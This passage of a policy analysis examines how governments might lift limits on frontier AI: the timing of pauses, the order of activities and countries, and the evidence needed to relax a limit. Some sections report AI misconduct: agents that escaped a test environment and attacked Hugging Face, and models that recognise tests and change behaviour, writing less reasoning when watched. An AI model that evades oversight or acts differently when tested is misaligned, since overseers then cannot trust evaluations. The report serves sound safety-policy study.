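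AI safety may depend on both the passage of time and progress in AI itself. Laws, trained inspectors and secure data centres take time to put in place, and faster AI progress does not necessarily bring them sooner. But researchers may need stronger models to develop some safety methods, either to study or to help with the research. In Gan's scenario, safety knowledge depends mostly on time and the share of compute devoted to it, which helps explain why slower exits do well there. Trammell and Aschenbrenner restrict their main result to an acceleration of all technology together. A limit on frontier AI holds back one technology while defences elsewhere can continue to improve, so their result does not transfer directly.

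They also distinguish permanent stops from temporary limits. When the danger lies in taking new steps, a permanent stop reduces the risk because the later steps never happen. A limit that governments eventually lift only postpones those steps, so any lasting benefit has to come from what people do with the delay or how they manage the steps afterwards.

### Where the slow months should fall

That makes it important to time the delay for when it is most useful. Calero would place it in the critical window just below dangerous capability. Developers cross that window faster if a pause ends shortly before it.

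Gan's scenario illustrates the size of this effect. If the window is the upper half of the capability range, an unregulated company crosses it in 2.9 months. After a year's pause at the start and an immediate return, the crossing takes 2.1 months. With a replay it takes 2.9 months again, and with the minimum shares described above it takes 3.8. Each of the three policies adds about a year of delay somewhere in the takeoff, but only the minimum shares add time in the window.

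Calero's rising cap can be removed completely once developers are through the window, even if there is a large overhang, provided that the preparation has solved the problem. That condition is hard to meet because, as Calero accepts, the window can shift upwards as work at one level runs into diminishing returns, and new windows may keep appearing. Staying in the window also gives thieves longer to steal a powerful model and other developers longer to reach the same level, so staying there without doing useful work could leave everyone worse off.

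Gan's results give less support to waiting for the window. In the model, a month of delay lowers the total risk when

safety knowledge gained in the month × hazard still ahead > hazard of standing still for the month

At the start of the takeoff, nearly all the hazard lies ahead, and pausing development adds little risk. Near the end, there is less hazard left to prevent, and the current model is already dangerous during a pause. At the usual safety share, and with the same pace of development after the delay, an extra month of delay reduces cumulative hazard by 0.117 at the start but increases it after month 15.9.

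Calero assumes that safety research becomes more productive as models approach the danger, and Gan tests versions of this assumption. If productivity triples over the takeoff, the best time for a year's pause is still the very start, because early knowledge protects every later model. If instead half of the knowledge loses its value along the way, the best start moves to month 2.1, but the gain is negligible. Waiting helps noticeably only when both changes are combined. The best start is then month 9.2, and the pause leaves a risk of 27 percent instead of 30. Calero's argument therefore holds only if late research is much better and early research goes out of date. Even then, pausing too early raises the risk by only about three percentage points in this scenario.

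The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) reaches a conclusion closer to Calero's in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, but he asks which timing is best for people who are already alive. Delay is very harmful by this standard, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure diseases and ageing. In Bostrom's simplest model, launching superintelligence at once gives people alive today a longer life expectancy than never launching it, unless the risk that it kills everyone exceeds 97 percent. A policy that minimised the risk of catastrophe would wait much longer, but Bostrom leaves that aim and the interests of future generations for other work.

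The timing results are useful even to readers who reject that aim. The best delay is short if safety research is very fast, because the danger soon falls, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. The best delay is longest when progress is fairly slow but still worth waiting for. These longer delays usually last less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow.

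For many settings of the model, Bostrom recommends moving quickly to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and then pausing briefly before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This suggests lifting restrictions on development early and keeping those on deployment for longer. Bostrom's pause comes before the finished system has spread through the economy, which should lower the state hazard while researchers study it. Gan's finding that a late pause can raise the risk applies to a different scenario, in which the company's most capable model keeps running throughout the pause.

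How far the risk would fall depends on how securely developers can contain the model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a test environment, so a model can be dangerous to run even if customers have no access to it. If developers can contain a very capable model, a late pause gives safety researchers the best material to work on. If they cannot, a late pause exposes everyone to the most dangerous model for longer, and an earlier pause would have been safer.

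## Which activities and which developers could be released first?

A full pause restricts several activities, and governments could lift the limits on each at a different time, for everyone or only for some developers and countries. Bostrom suggests lifting limits on development before limits on deployment, but many other orders are possible. Most proposals begin with the activities that seem to add least to capability, though nearly every activity adds something.

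### Six activities to free separately

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) separates three powers authorities may need: restricting training, restricting inference (running a finished model) and restricting post-training (further training that refines a model). If developers have already trained dangerous models, limits on training come too late, and authorities have to control inference. The table divides these activities further.

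| Activity | What early release would gain | What could leak into capability progress |
|---|---|---|
| Use of existing models | Revenue, and wider benefits from models that people already have | Outputs and customer logs that become training data |
| Safety research | Knowledge that makes later steps safer | Methods that also make models stronger |
| Small or specialised training runs | Models for science and industry | Experiments that improve algorithms for large runs |
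| Large training runs | Stronger models, for customers and for safety researchers to study | Everything, since these runs produce the next frontier model |
| Automated AI research | Faster research of every kind, including safety | A faster pace in all the other activities |
| Public release | Revenue, and time for society to adapt to each model | Outputs that rivals can learn from |

Governments may never need to restrict ordinary use of existing models. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) argues that companies could stop building stronger models tomorrow while everyone kept using the current ones, which people are far from using fully. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) proposes that, if pacing becomes necessary, companies move resources from the riskiest research into safety work and wider use of existing AI. Safety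 work and the use of existing models could therefore be exempt from the start.

Safety research needs compute, which has to come from either customers or capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares the two sources using the takeoff scenario from the previous section. Suppose customers give up services worth about two months of the takeoff, and capability research continues at full speed. A constant safety share of 14.8 percent then lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 percent to 58 percent. For the same loss to customers, a share of 25.8 percent early in the takeoff that later drops to the usual 5 percent lowers the risk to 52 percent. Taking compute from capability research is better if customers could not use the chips it frees when the takeoff ends, or if they have already given up a lot.

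An exemption for small training runs is harder to judge. Calero attributes most algorithmic progress to experiments outside the final training runs, which suggests that the exemption would let much of that progress continue. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important innovations help mainly at large scale, which suggests that it would allow less. Size is also a poor test on its own, because post-training can improve a frontier model substantially with little compute. An exemption would allow less progress at the frontier if it covered only models that start well below it.

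Allowing large training runs before automated AI research looks safer than the reverse. If companies may automate their research while large runs remain banned, they will pile up unused algorithms faster, and the first large run after the ban can use all of them. If large runs are allowed first and companies must do research with older models, each new model is still an advance, but it does not immediately speed up work on the next one.

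### Laggards, leaders or everyone at once

*AI breakout time* (2026) points out that a pause can either freeze each company at its own level or let the laggards catch up with the leader. Governments would have the same choice when lifting a pause. They could first let the other companies train up to the leader's level, while still barring everyone from going beyond it.

Letting trailing companies catch up to the strongest existing model would restore some competition without creating a stronger one. It would also weaken the incentive to race before a limit begins, since a company ahead on the starting date could not expect to keep its advantage. But more companies would hold models near the dangerous level, and thieves would have more places to steal one from.

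*AI breakout time* gives a reason to set the catch-up level below the leader's. The paper borrows from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. It proposes a permitted level of AI low enough that a skilled and well-funded team would need two to three years to get from there to dangerous capability. Because AI speeds up its own development, going from 80 to 100 percent of the way takes less time than going from 60 to 80, so a level that is harmless in itself can be too high to share widely. The proposal would even have companies destroy the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of some existing models to lengthen the time remaining.

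Lifting limits on the leading developers first makes sense if they also have the best safeguards. A developer that expects to resume as soon as it meets a safety standard has a reason to invest in meeting it. But the largest companies can most easily afford that investment, so the rule could entrench them. Competitors would also press for their own limits to be lifted soon after. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI's 2025 safety framework already says the company might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

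An older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, addresses this pressure. When a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops certain research and the other developers stop related work. Each resumes only after meeting conditions. The company that finds the problem loses less ground to its rivals, so it has less reason to avoid testing for dangerous capabilities.

The simplest way to treat companies equally is to limit each to the same share of its compute. The AI Futures Project likes this because a government cannot use a uniform share to punish a company it dislikes, whereas a risk assessment leaves more room for bias. Equal shares still favour large companies. Under the same 5 percent limit, a company with four times a rival's compute can use four times as much for capability research, and under Gan's square-root assumption it would progress twice as fast. Allowing every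 company the same absolute amount of compute would favour smaller companies instead, and would give large ones a reason to split up their research in name only.

### Which country goes first

When one country limits its own companies, the response of foreign rivals depends on which activity it frees. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not learn from US advances. Much of the difference comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chinese companies also buy training data for less a few months after US companies have paid full price for it.

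If the United States lets its companies release models to the public but keeps training under tight limits, Chinese companies can go on learning from the best American models while the frontier moves slowly, and the gap shrinks. ChinaTalk expects such limits to erase a good part of the US lead but not all of it, partly because each further step in capability requires multiplying the compute and China is short of chips. If the United States instead frees training but holds each model back from the public for six extra months, Chinese companies have to learn from models about six months older, and the gap probably stays the same or widens. But capability keeps growing at full speed inside the US companies, so the delay does not slow the frontier.

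Technical defences against distillation only partly change this. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. But when a model writes software, customers can still see the commands it issues and the code it produces. Public release may therefore leak coding ability more than other skills, and a government would least want that ability to spread because it matters most for automated AI research.

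Under the nine-month wait, the public would get new models before their developers could use them for AI research. The AI Futures Project sees this as an advantage because society would have more time to respond. But unless access controls kept them out, Chinese companies could use a new American model in their own research up to nine months before its developer could.

Neither country in a two-country treaty is likely to accept having its limits lifted second. The leader would lose its advantage if the trailing country were released first, and the trailing country would have little reason to stay in the treaty if the leader were. Raising both countries' limits by the same multiple on the same day avoids the dispute over order but preserves whatever advantage existed when the treaty began.

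### From a pause to minimum shares to a risk ceiling

The AI Futures Project proposes starting with crude rules that governments could impose almost at once, then replacing them with better rules that take longer to prepare. Governments would start with a pause, then allow some training again under either minimum shares or the nine-month wait. The group recommends choosing only one of these. A risk ceiling would come last. If catastrophic capabilities seem far enough away, governments might skip the pause.

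The simplest pause leaves out safety research because inspectors would struggle to distinguish it from capability research. It returns with the minimum shares, at about 5 percent. The group chose a share low enough to do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capability. Companies would have to publish the results and the code, except for approved secrets such as a model's architecture. Auditors with full access to the records would decide on requests to withhold more. Once the arrangement produced safety progress without much capability progress, the minimum would rise to about 25 percent.

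The effect of this increase on capability research depends on the customer minimum. If the customer minimum is 70 percent, a 5 percent safety minimum leaves up to 25 percent of compute for capability research. Raising the safety minimum to 25 percent cuts that to 5 percent, which slows capability research by more than half under the square-root assumption. The step would therefore tighten the limit, although it looks like part of a gradual release. Governments could avoid this by starting with a customer minimum of 90 percent and lowering it to 70 percent as the safety minimum rises, which keeps capability research at 5 percent of compute throughout.

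Gan's results also favour the opposite order for safety compute, with the largest share at the beginning. The AI Futures Project starts with a small share because nobody has yet tested the publication rules. The two approaches are compatible if testing happens early enough, and the group recommends a trial of a 5 to 20 percent minimum as preparation. A government that began the trial only after a pause would lose some of its most valuable months for safety research.

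The choice between minimum shares and the nine-month wait depends on where extra time is most useful. According to the AI Futures Project, the wait would allow faster progress at low capability levels and slow it more at high ones. It would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage AI research or train its successor to share its own goals. In Gan's model, if people learn nothing from the extra time, the wait raises the risk of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points and minimum shares raise it by 5.4. Under ten sets of assumptions about how safety research might work, minimum shares lower the risk by 15 to 71 points, while the wait's effect ranges from a 12-point rise to a 36-point fall. Minimum shares do better partly because they include extra compute for safety research. The AI Futures Project would let a government add a safety minimum to the wait, which should narrow the difference.

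The group prefers a risk ceiling in the long run because it rewards companies for making AI safer as well as for slowing down. A company could stay under the ceiling by using less efficient algorithms that people understand better, or by withdrawing a model that had tried to deceive its developers. But moving to a ceiling might not speed up development. If safety research goes badly, this last stage of the sequence could be the strictest. When safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes, a ceiling in force from the start delays development by 25 months, and at a quarter of that productivity, by 52 months. The minimum shares delay it by 12 months in every case.

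### How Plan A resumes training

In the Plan A scenario, development stops and restarts twice. After the United States and China reach a deal, training halts while both countries declare their chips and negotiate the rules. According to the AI Futures Project, they modify data centres so that the chips can run models but not train them. Training then resumes under inspection. According to Gan, the deal begins in 2029, and frontier development pauses again in 2035 with AI at the level of top human experts, then restarts in 2040.

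The first restart frees most activities at once and relies on openness to control them. Companies may train only in data centres that inspectors audit, and they must publish their research. The publication rule weakens the incentive to look for dangerous shortcuts, since a company that found one would have to share it with its competitors.

The publication rule favours laggards, who receive the leaders' algorithms without having to run the experiments. Plan A therefore advises companies to keep the weights of frontier models secret, so that a hidden project cannot copy a finished model. The AI Futures Project is less keen on full publication if the United States acts alone, because Chinese companies would gain American methods and owe nothing in return. This matters less if they would have stolen the methods anyway. The group's domestic proposal requires publication only for safety research.

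Plan A also caps growth in the production of chips and robots at fourfold a year. The world's AI compute is now growing 2.6-fold a year, so the cap would start to limit production only once AI and robots had made factories much faster to build. In the early years, publication and inspection would be the main limits on capability.

### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a working paper that proposed using chip design to set which activities a pause covers. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explained to Nautilus that under the proposal, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which lack some of the operations that training needs. The new chips could also be built to run only models that had passed a safety standard. Inspectors would monitor the existing training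 chips until the new ones could replace them.

Customers could keep using approved models throughout a pause, and companies could serve them more cheaply. Chips with a particular model's weights built in already exist, but few companies want them because a better model soon makes them obsolete, a drawback that a pause would remove.

Holliday puts the length of the pause at "maybe 10 years", provided both the United States and China take part. Three of the authors write in Mint that it could last a decade or more, depending on factors such as how quickly training becomes more efficient. These figures describe how long governments could sustain the pause. The Mint article sets no end date or conditions for ending it, but it suggests one partial release. With enough cooperation, countries could set up "scientific preserves", where researchers would use training chips under international supervision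 for work they declare in advance and carry out openly.

A preserve would lift limits on training according to where it happens, rather than its size or purpose. Inspectors could watch a few known sites more easily than thousands of small runs across the world. The results would be harder to contain, since researchers who learn of a better algorithm at a site would still remember it when they leave.

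The design would also limit how abruptly the pause could end. If countries had phased out their training chips, ending the pause would have to wait until factories made new ones. Inference-only chips would be of little direct use in a burst of training, so the overhang would consist mostly of algorithms and data. This protection would be weak in the first few years, while the old chips were still in place. The companies whose models were built into the chips would have reason to resist an exit, because a new model could make their hardware obsolete. Mint warns that these companies could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulated them.

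### OpenAI's successive limits

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, would allow greater capability one level at a time. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose an initial limit on how far AI may surpass people, followed by higher limits. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. The first limit would depend on whether people can reliably monitor what a model does. OpenAI suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one way to define the levels.

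The proposal, as reported, lets companies carry out large training runs, automate their research and release models as long as they stay below the current limit. They could therefore reach each limit quickly and stop there while compute and algorithmic improvements accumulated. Each limit would then work like a separate pause, with its own overhang and its own exit. Developers could also jump past several limits at once, because they cannot know exactly how capable a model will be before they train it.

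Limits could rise when safeguards improve or as human capabilities grow, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The term "human capabilities" needs a careful definition, because if people count as more capable when they have better AI tools, each generation of models could help justify a higher limit for the next.

Developers' incentives would depend on whether they pass a limit one at a time or together. If each may continue as soon as it has demonstrated its safeguards, a developer gains a lead by doing good safety work. A company gains little by finishing early if all must wait for the slowest, and a laggard can hold up its competitors. OpenAI wants common standards so that companies don't lose their position by being cautious. It cites its September pause in training and testing its most capable models, which it says put it at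 a competitive disadvantage.

### When the categories blur

Every partial release depends on someone being able to tell permitted activities from forbidden ones. That is hard to tell from the chips alone, because the same chips can be used for both. In a securities filing quoted by Gan, Anthropic describes its chips as "a single, fungible pool" that it can direct to research, customers or internal use.

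Small leaks matter because the permitted categories are much larger than the forbidden one. In the AI Futures Project's example, secretly diverting one fourteenth of the customers' 70 percent would double the 5 percent meant for capability research. The same would happen if a fifth of the 25 percent for safety produced equally useful capability results, as the AI Futures Project assumes in its forecasts. Under the square-root assumption, either leak alone would speed up capability research by about 41 percent, and both together by about 73 percent.

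A company could get training data from its customers through deals that could look like ordinary business. An outside firm could pay to generate synthetic data with the company's model, select the best examples and sell them back. The company could also train on records of its customers' conversations. During a pause, it could stockpile both kinds of data until training resumes. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on any data from the services they provide to customers. Auditors inside the companies and whistleblower protections would help enforce this. Engineers would still find ways to run models more efficiently, which would also make later research cheaper.

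Requiring companies to publish their safety research reduces the benefit of disguising capability work as safety work, because competitors get the results too. But a company that must publish its code may avoid using its best methods in safety experiments, which makes the research less relevant to the models that matter. The AI Futures Project suggests that auditors instead keep the work private, estimate how much it would help the company's own models, and adjust the safety minimum to match. This preserves the quality of the research but requires auditors to make the kind of judgment that publication was meant to avoid.

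A ban on using new models for AI research has a similar weakness, because much of that research is ordinary programming. An auditor who sees a model repairing a data pipeline has to know what the pipeline is for to tell whether the ban applies. Exceptions for testing and monitoring would be useful, but the group would drop them if they proved too easy for companies to exploit.

Closer inspection could allow limits to distinguish more finely between activities. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a scheme in which US and Chinese inspectors would enter frontier companies and read their internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. The inspectors could probably verify a ban on autonomous AI research or a limit on post-training, which they could not do by counting chips. Each country's leading companies would have to open their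 research to the other country's inspectors.

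## What evidence should be required before a limit is relaxed?

A government can lift a limit after a set time or once somebody has shown that stronger AI would be safe enough. A date is easy to check, but reaching it doesn't show how dangerous stronger AI would be, so a government that relies on one accepts an unknown risk. Requiring evidence of safety addresses the danger directly, but nobody yet knows how to make that evidence convincing for models much stronger than today's, so the government can't know how long the limit would last.

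### The candidate conditions

Finke grades possible conditions on four criteria. Accuracy means the condition tracks the real danger, even if interested parties try to distort it. Verifiability means every party can tell whether the condition holds. Preservation of sovereignty means governments keep control of their own decisions and have a plausible way out if they change their minds. Precedent means similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties. Finke imagines a treaty between the NATO countries and China in which all the governments fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. For them, accuracy would probably matter most, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

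| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Progress in preparedness (expert consensus or demonstrated safety methods) | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint international AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Conditions to be written later | Not applicable | Not applicable | High | Medium |
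| Public consent | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated |

Preparedness covers everything that reduces the danger, from safety research to society's ability to cope with cyberattacks and job losses. It is the only condition Finke rates high for accuracy, and it is the hardest to define.

A council of experts could judge preparedness, but somebody has to decide what to ask them. The council could estimate the probability of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the limit. Governments might not accept the answer, because they may be more or less cautious than the council, or care more about unemployment than about rogue AI. The council could instead judge whether researchers had solved a list of specific problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. That is easier to check, but the list might omit problems that turn out to matter.

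A limit could also be relaxed once safety methods have been shown to work in practice. Finke considers mathematical proofs that a model cannot produce certain harmful outputs, a complete account of the concepts a model uses to reach its answers, and resistance to determined attackers. Only the last is close to current practice, and its results depend heavily on how the test is run. In one trial, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the challenge was opened to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that required a model to withstand attack would have to state how many attackers, with what skills and for how long. Finke considers none of these methods sufficient alone.

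An absence of incidents is weaker evidence because it comes only from models that the limit already permits, and stronger models may fail in ways that these cannot. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause an incident on purpose. One database recorded 370 incidents in 2025, of which 211 involved malicious actors. Finke rates this evidence as highly verifiable, which seems generous because it is often unclear whether the AI, its user or its manufacturer was responsible for an incident. Even an honestly kept record must cover a long period before it provides much evidence about rare disasters.

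A joint international project would reduce the pressure to race, so creating one could justify relaxing the limit for that project while everyone else stayed under the old rules. But the project would still need its own conditions for building stronger models. If the treaty required a particular country to join before the limit could be relaxed, that country could keep the limit in force by staying out.

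Public consent is missing from Finke's list. It would be an inaccurate test of safety, because voters are poorly placed to measure the danger, but it would establish whether the people who would bear the risk are willing to accept it. A referendum would be easy to verify, while the result of an opinion poll would depend on its wording. Rodriguez reports that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, but most countries have little polling on the question. A worldwide limit would also need a rule for what happens when the public agrees to relax it in one country and refuses in another.

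### Finke's five-year treaty

Finke recommends defining sufficient preparedness later, because nobody can define it yet. The model is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments that were unsure how to protect the ozone layer committed to research before agreeing on binding cuts. AI develops too fast for restrictions to wait, so Finke would impose them at once and postpone only the conditions for relaxing them.

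A new organisation would draft the conditions over five years, and could meanwhile observe how the restrictions affected safety research. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic disruption of society. All the parties would normally have to approve them, but Finke suggests a variation in which only a designated subset must agree. Without approval, the treaty would end after five years, or seven with an extension.

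If the governments fail to agree, the treaty falls back on a date. This is its weak point, because a date is the least accurate condition in the table and these governments supposedly care most about accuracy. A fallback that kept the limit in place would avoid this problem, but fewer governments might sign a treaty that one member could prolong indefinitely.

### What existing proposals would require

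Other proposals require more before a limit can be lifted. The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter from October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and controllably. Scher and colleagues' 2025 draft treaty, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, keeps its restrictions in place until several conditions are all met. The conditions in Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) are narrower, applying only to work that developers have stopped after a failed test.

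| Proposal | What has to come first | What happens until then |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | The ban continues |
| Scher and colleagues | Consensus that alignment methods work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious joint project under global monitoring | The restrictions continue |
| Alaga and Schuett | Analysis of the dangerous capability, precautions against it, and agreed safety thresholds | The affected work stays paused |
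| Finke | Conditions that the parties approve within five years | The treaty ends after five years, or seven with an extension |
| Amodei | 60 to 90 days after each new frontier model | The model does no capability research |

The first two rely on consensus but leave open how many dissenters would prevent it. Experts now disagree so widely about the danger that this number could decide whether a limit is relaxed. Finke suggests surveying AI experts in the United States and China about the main risks and the best remedies, and expects the first answers to be contradictory.

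A September 2026 statement on the New York State Assembly's website asks companies to work together on pacing until progress in safety has "demonstrably surpassed" the race for capability. Safety and capability have no common unit, so applying this standard would require defining how much safety each level of capability needs. Alaga and Schuett propose a less demanding standard, under which developers can resume once they have dealt with the danger that a test found, even if other dangers remain undiscovered.

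The waiting period Amodei proposes would end without requiring any evidence, unless a regulator extended it. It would apply to new models with significantly greater capabilities, according to *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). The regulator could use the time to examine a model before the model is used to speed up research on its successor. But the proposal, as Lifland quotes it, does not say what the regulator would have to find to extend the wait.

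A waiting period for each new model would cause only a modest delay because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 126 days, and that Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would postpone it by 37. The total is longer than a single wait because the wait repeats with each new model. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These delays are well short of the one or two extra years that Amodei hoped pacing might provide.

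### A fixed delay or a fixed risk

In Gan's model, a rule that sets dates or shares of compute fixes how long development takes, whatever safety research achieves. If the research goes badly, the risk is higher but the delay stays the same. Under a safety condition such as a risk ceiling, the company slows down when the assessed risk reaches the ceiling, and moves compute from capability research into safety research until it can proceed. The delay therefore grows if safety research goes badly.

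Gan compares this to the choice in economics between a pollution tax and a cap. A tax fixes the price of emissions and lets the quantity vary, while a cap does the reverse. With AI, the unknown is the productivity of safety research. The table shows it relative to the fitted value, which is 8.3 percent a month in Gan's scenario.

| Productivity of safety research | Delay under minimum shares | Delay under the risk ceiling |
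|---|---|---|
| Fitted value | 12 months | 12 months |
| Half | 12 months | 25 months |
| A quarter | 12 months | 52 months |

A rival could catch up during a long delay. Gan assumes the leading country can tolerate a delay of at most 12 months and asks when a government could promise both a maximum delay and a maximum risk. The answer depends on how much safety knowledge the final model needs and how quickly researchers can produce it.

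The final model in the scenario has a state hazard of 2.82 a month before any safety knowledge reduces it. The ceiling for the three leading companies together is 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent each. Safety research therefore has to cut the hazard by a factor of about 57. If a company put all its compute into safety research, it would halve the hazard every 2.9 months, and it would need nearly six halvings:

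minimum learning time = ln(2.82 / 0.0492) / 0.236 ≈ 17.2 months

Here 0.236 is the fastest monthly growth of safety knowledge at the fitted productivity. At that rate, the learning takes at least 17.2 months. Development normally takes 18 months and may take 12 more, which leaves 30 months for the learning. At half the fitted productivity, the learning alone would take more than 34 months. The two promises become incompatible when productivity falls below 17.2/30, or about 0.57, of the fitted value. No schedule, pause or order of research can lower this threshold, because it already assumes that every chip is used for safety research for the whole period.

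Relaxing either promise lowers the threshold. With a permitted delay of 24 months, the same formula gives 0.41. Doubling the risk ceiling lowers the threshold only to 0.47, because the lab then needs just one fewer halving.

Even 0.57 is optimistic, because a company that puts all its compute into safety cannot also develop the final model. Gan finds a workable policy only when productivity is at least 0.69. Under that policy, the company does only safety research for a year, then does a replay with all spare compute devoted to safety. At 0.69, this leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe. Gan does not establish whether any policy would work between 0.57 and 0.69.

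A government that wants to promise both therefore needs evidence about safety research as a whole, as well as about particular models. It has to know how much danger a month of research removes and whether the results carry over to stronger models. Nobody has measured this. Applying new safety methods to a series of increasingly capable models could at least show whether the methods keep working, although it would not quantify the risk of catastrophe.

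A monthly ceiling can also allow a high total risk. If the three companies' combined risk stayed exactly at the scenario's ceiling for all 30 months, the total risk of catastrophe would be 77 percent. The total is far lower under Gan's better policies because they approach the ceiling only near the end. A government that wants to limit total risk could set a limit for the whole period, so that a company that took more risk early would have to take less later.

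Either version needs assessors who can tell a monthly risk of 1 percent from one of 5 percent. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* warns against putting much trust in such numbers and recommends examining how a disaster could happen. The article claims no expertise in AI and draws on long experience of arguments about environmental catastrophe. Its advice is compatible with a ceiling that assessors use to organise evidence about theft, sabotage and loss of control, but much less so with a law that treats an estimate of 0.9 percent as permission and one of 1.1 percent as a prohibition.

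### Who would try to distort the evidence

Companies that want to resume development have a lot of money at stake, and Finke expects them to work hard to satisfy any condition, whether or not this makes AI safer. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that any specification for a risk report could prevent a determined company from gaming it. Anthropic already has one safety framework to comply with California law and another as its own policy, which suggests to him that a company will write a separate document for the regulator if necessary.

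Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues more broadly against relying on such reports. A safety case is a company's argument that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. Under this form of pacing, a company has to stop if outside auditors find the argument unconvincing. Westover believes that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgments under heavy pressure to let development continue, and they would probably approve dangerous models.

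Vague standards also make it easier to favour one company over another. A company that must stop if it finds dangerous behaviour has less reason to run the tests that would reveal it. Westover adds that the same uncertainty could lead to the opposite mistake, a pause so long that an adversary builds powerful AI first.

For now, Westover would use simpler limits, such as a cap on research compute or a six-month wait before models are allowed to do AI research, while scientists develop better ways to assess risk. This is a strong argument against making the start of a limit depend on safety cases, but they would still be needed to end one. Westover wants an international ban to last until there is a science of building powerful AI safely, and somebody would have to decide when that science was good enough.

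Opponents of relaxing a limit can distort the evidence too. They could demand another study after each success, or provoke an incident just before a decision. A rival country might dispute sound evidence to hold back the leader, and a company that had fallen behind might do the same to a competitor. A treaty could make this harder by requiring objectors to identify a specific danger and the test that would settle their objection.

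Work done during a delay can be useful without showing that it is safe to relax a limit. According to The Straits Times, Amodei said that postponing Anthropic's next training run had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. That figure does not show how many serious weaknesses remain or whether a capable attacker would still get in.

### Models that recognise tests

Evidence can mislead even when everyone is honest, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Before OpenAI released Astra, testers found that the model could tell about half the time that it was being tested, according to Rodriguez. When they told Astra that someone was reading its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers), it wrote much less. The testers said they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

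Test results may still be useful for comparing models, even if they give the wrong rate of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is looking for. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests ranked them reasonably well. Surprisingly, the tests overstated misbehaviour, as the models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

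Assessors could use such tests to check a condition that a new model be no worse than its predecessor, but the tests alone could not show that the risk was below 1 percent a month, because that requires the actual rate. More capable models are also better at spotting artificial situations, so a test that worked at one stage of an exit might fail at the next. OpenAI supplements its fixed tests with observations from real use and with AI agents that search for bad behaviour, though it acknowledges that each method has limits.

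METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's claims about misalignment is the closest thing so far to an outside assessment of this kind. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

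Evidence that current models are safe mainly because they are weak supports continuing to use them, but it is a poor reason to relax a limit on capability. Relaxing the limit would allow stronger models, and that evidence would not apply to them. Assessors would need to know which parts of the safety case would still hold for those models.

Outsiders also have trouble checking METR's work. A German translation of its November report on the speed of Anthropic's research, in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, says that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. Some of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely but acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment more than was ideal. A treaty partner would have even more reason to object, since its security might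 depend on a conclusion it could not check.

### The perplexity dispute

One response to unreliable safety tests is to base limits on something developers can measure directly. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposes perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI suggests using for its successive limits. A model that always gave the correct next piece of text a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and better predictions lower it. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

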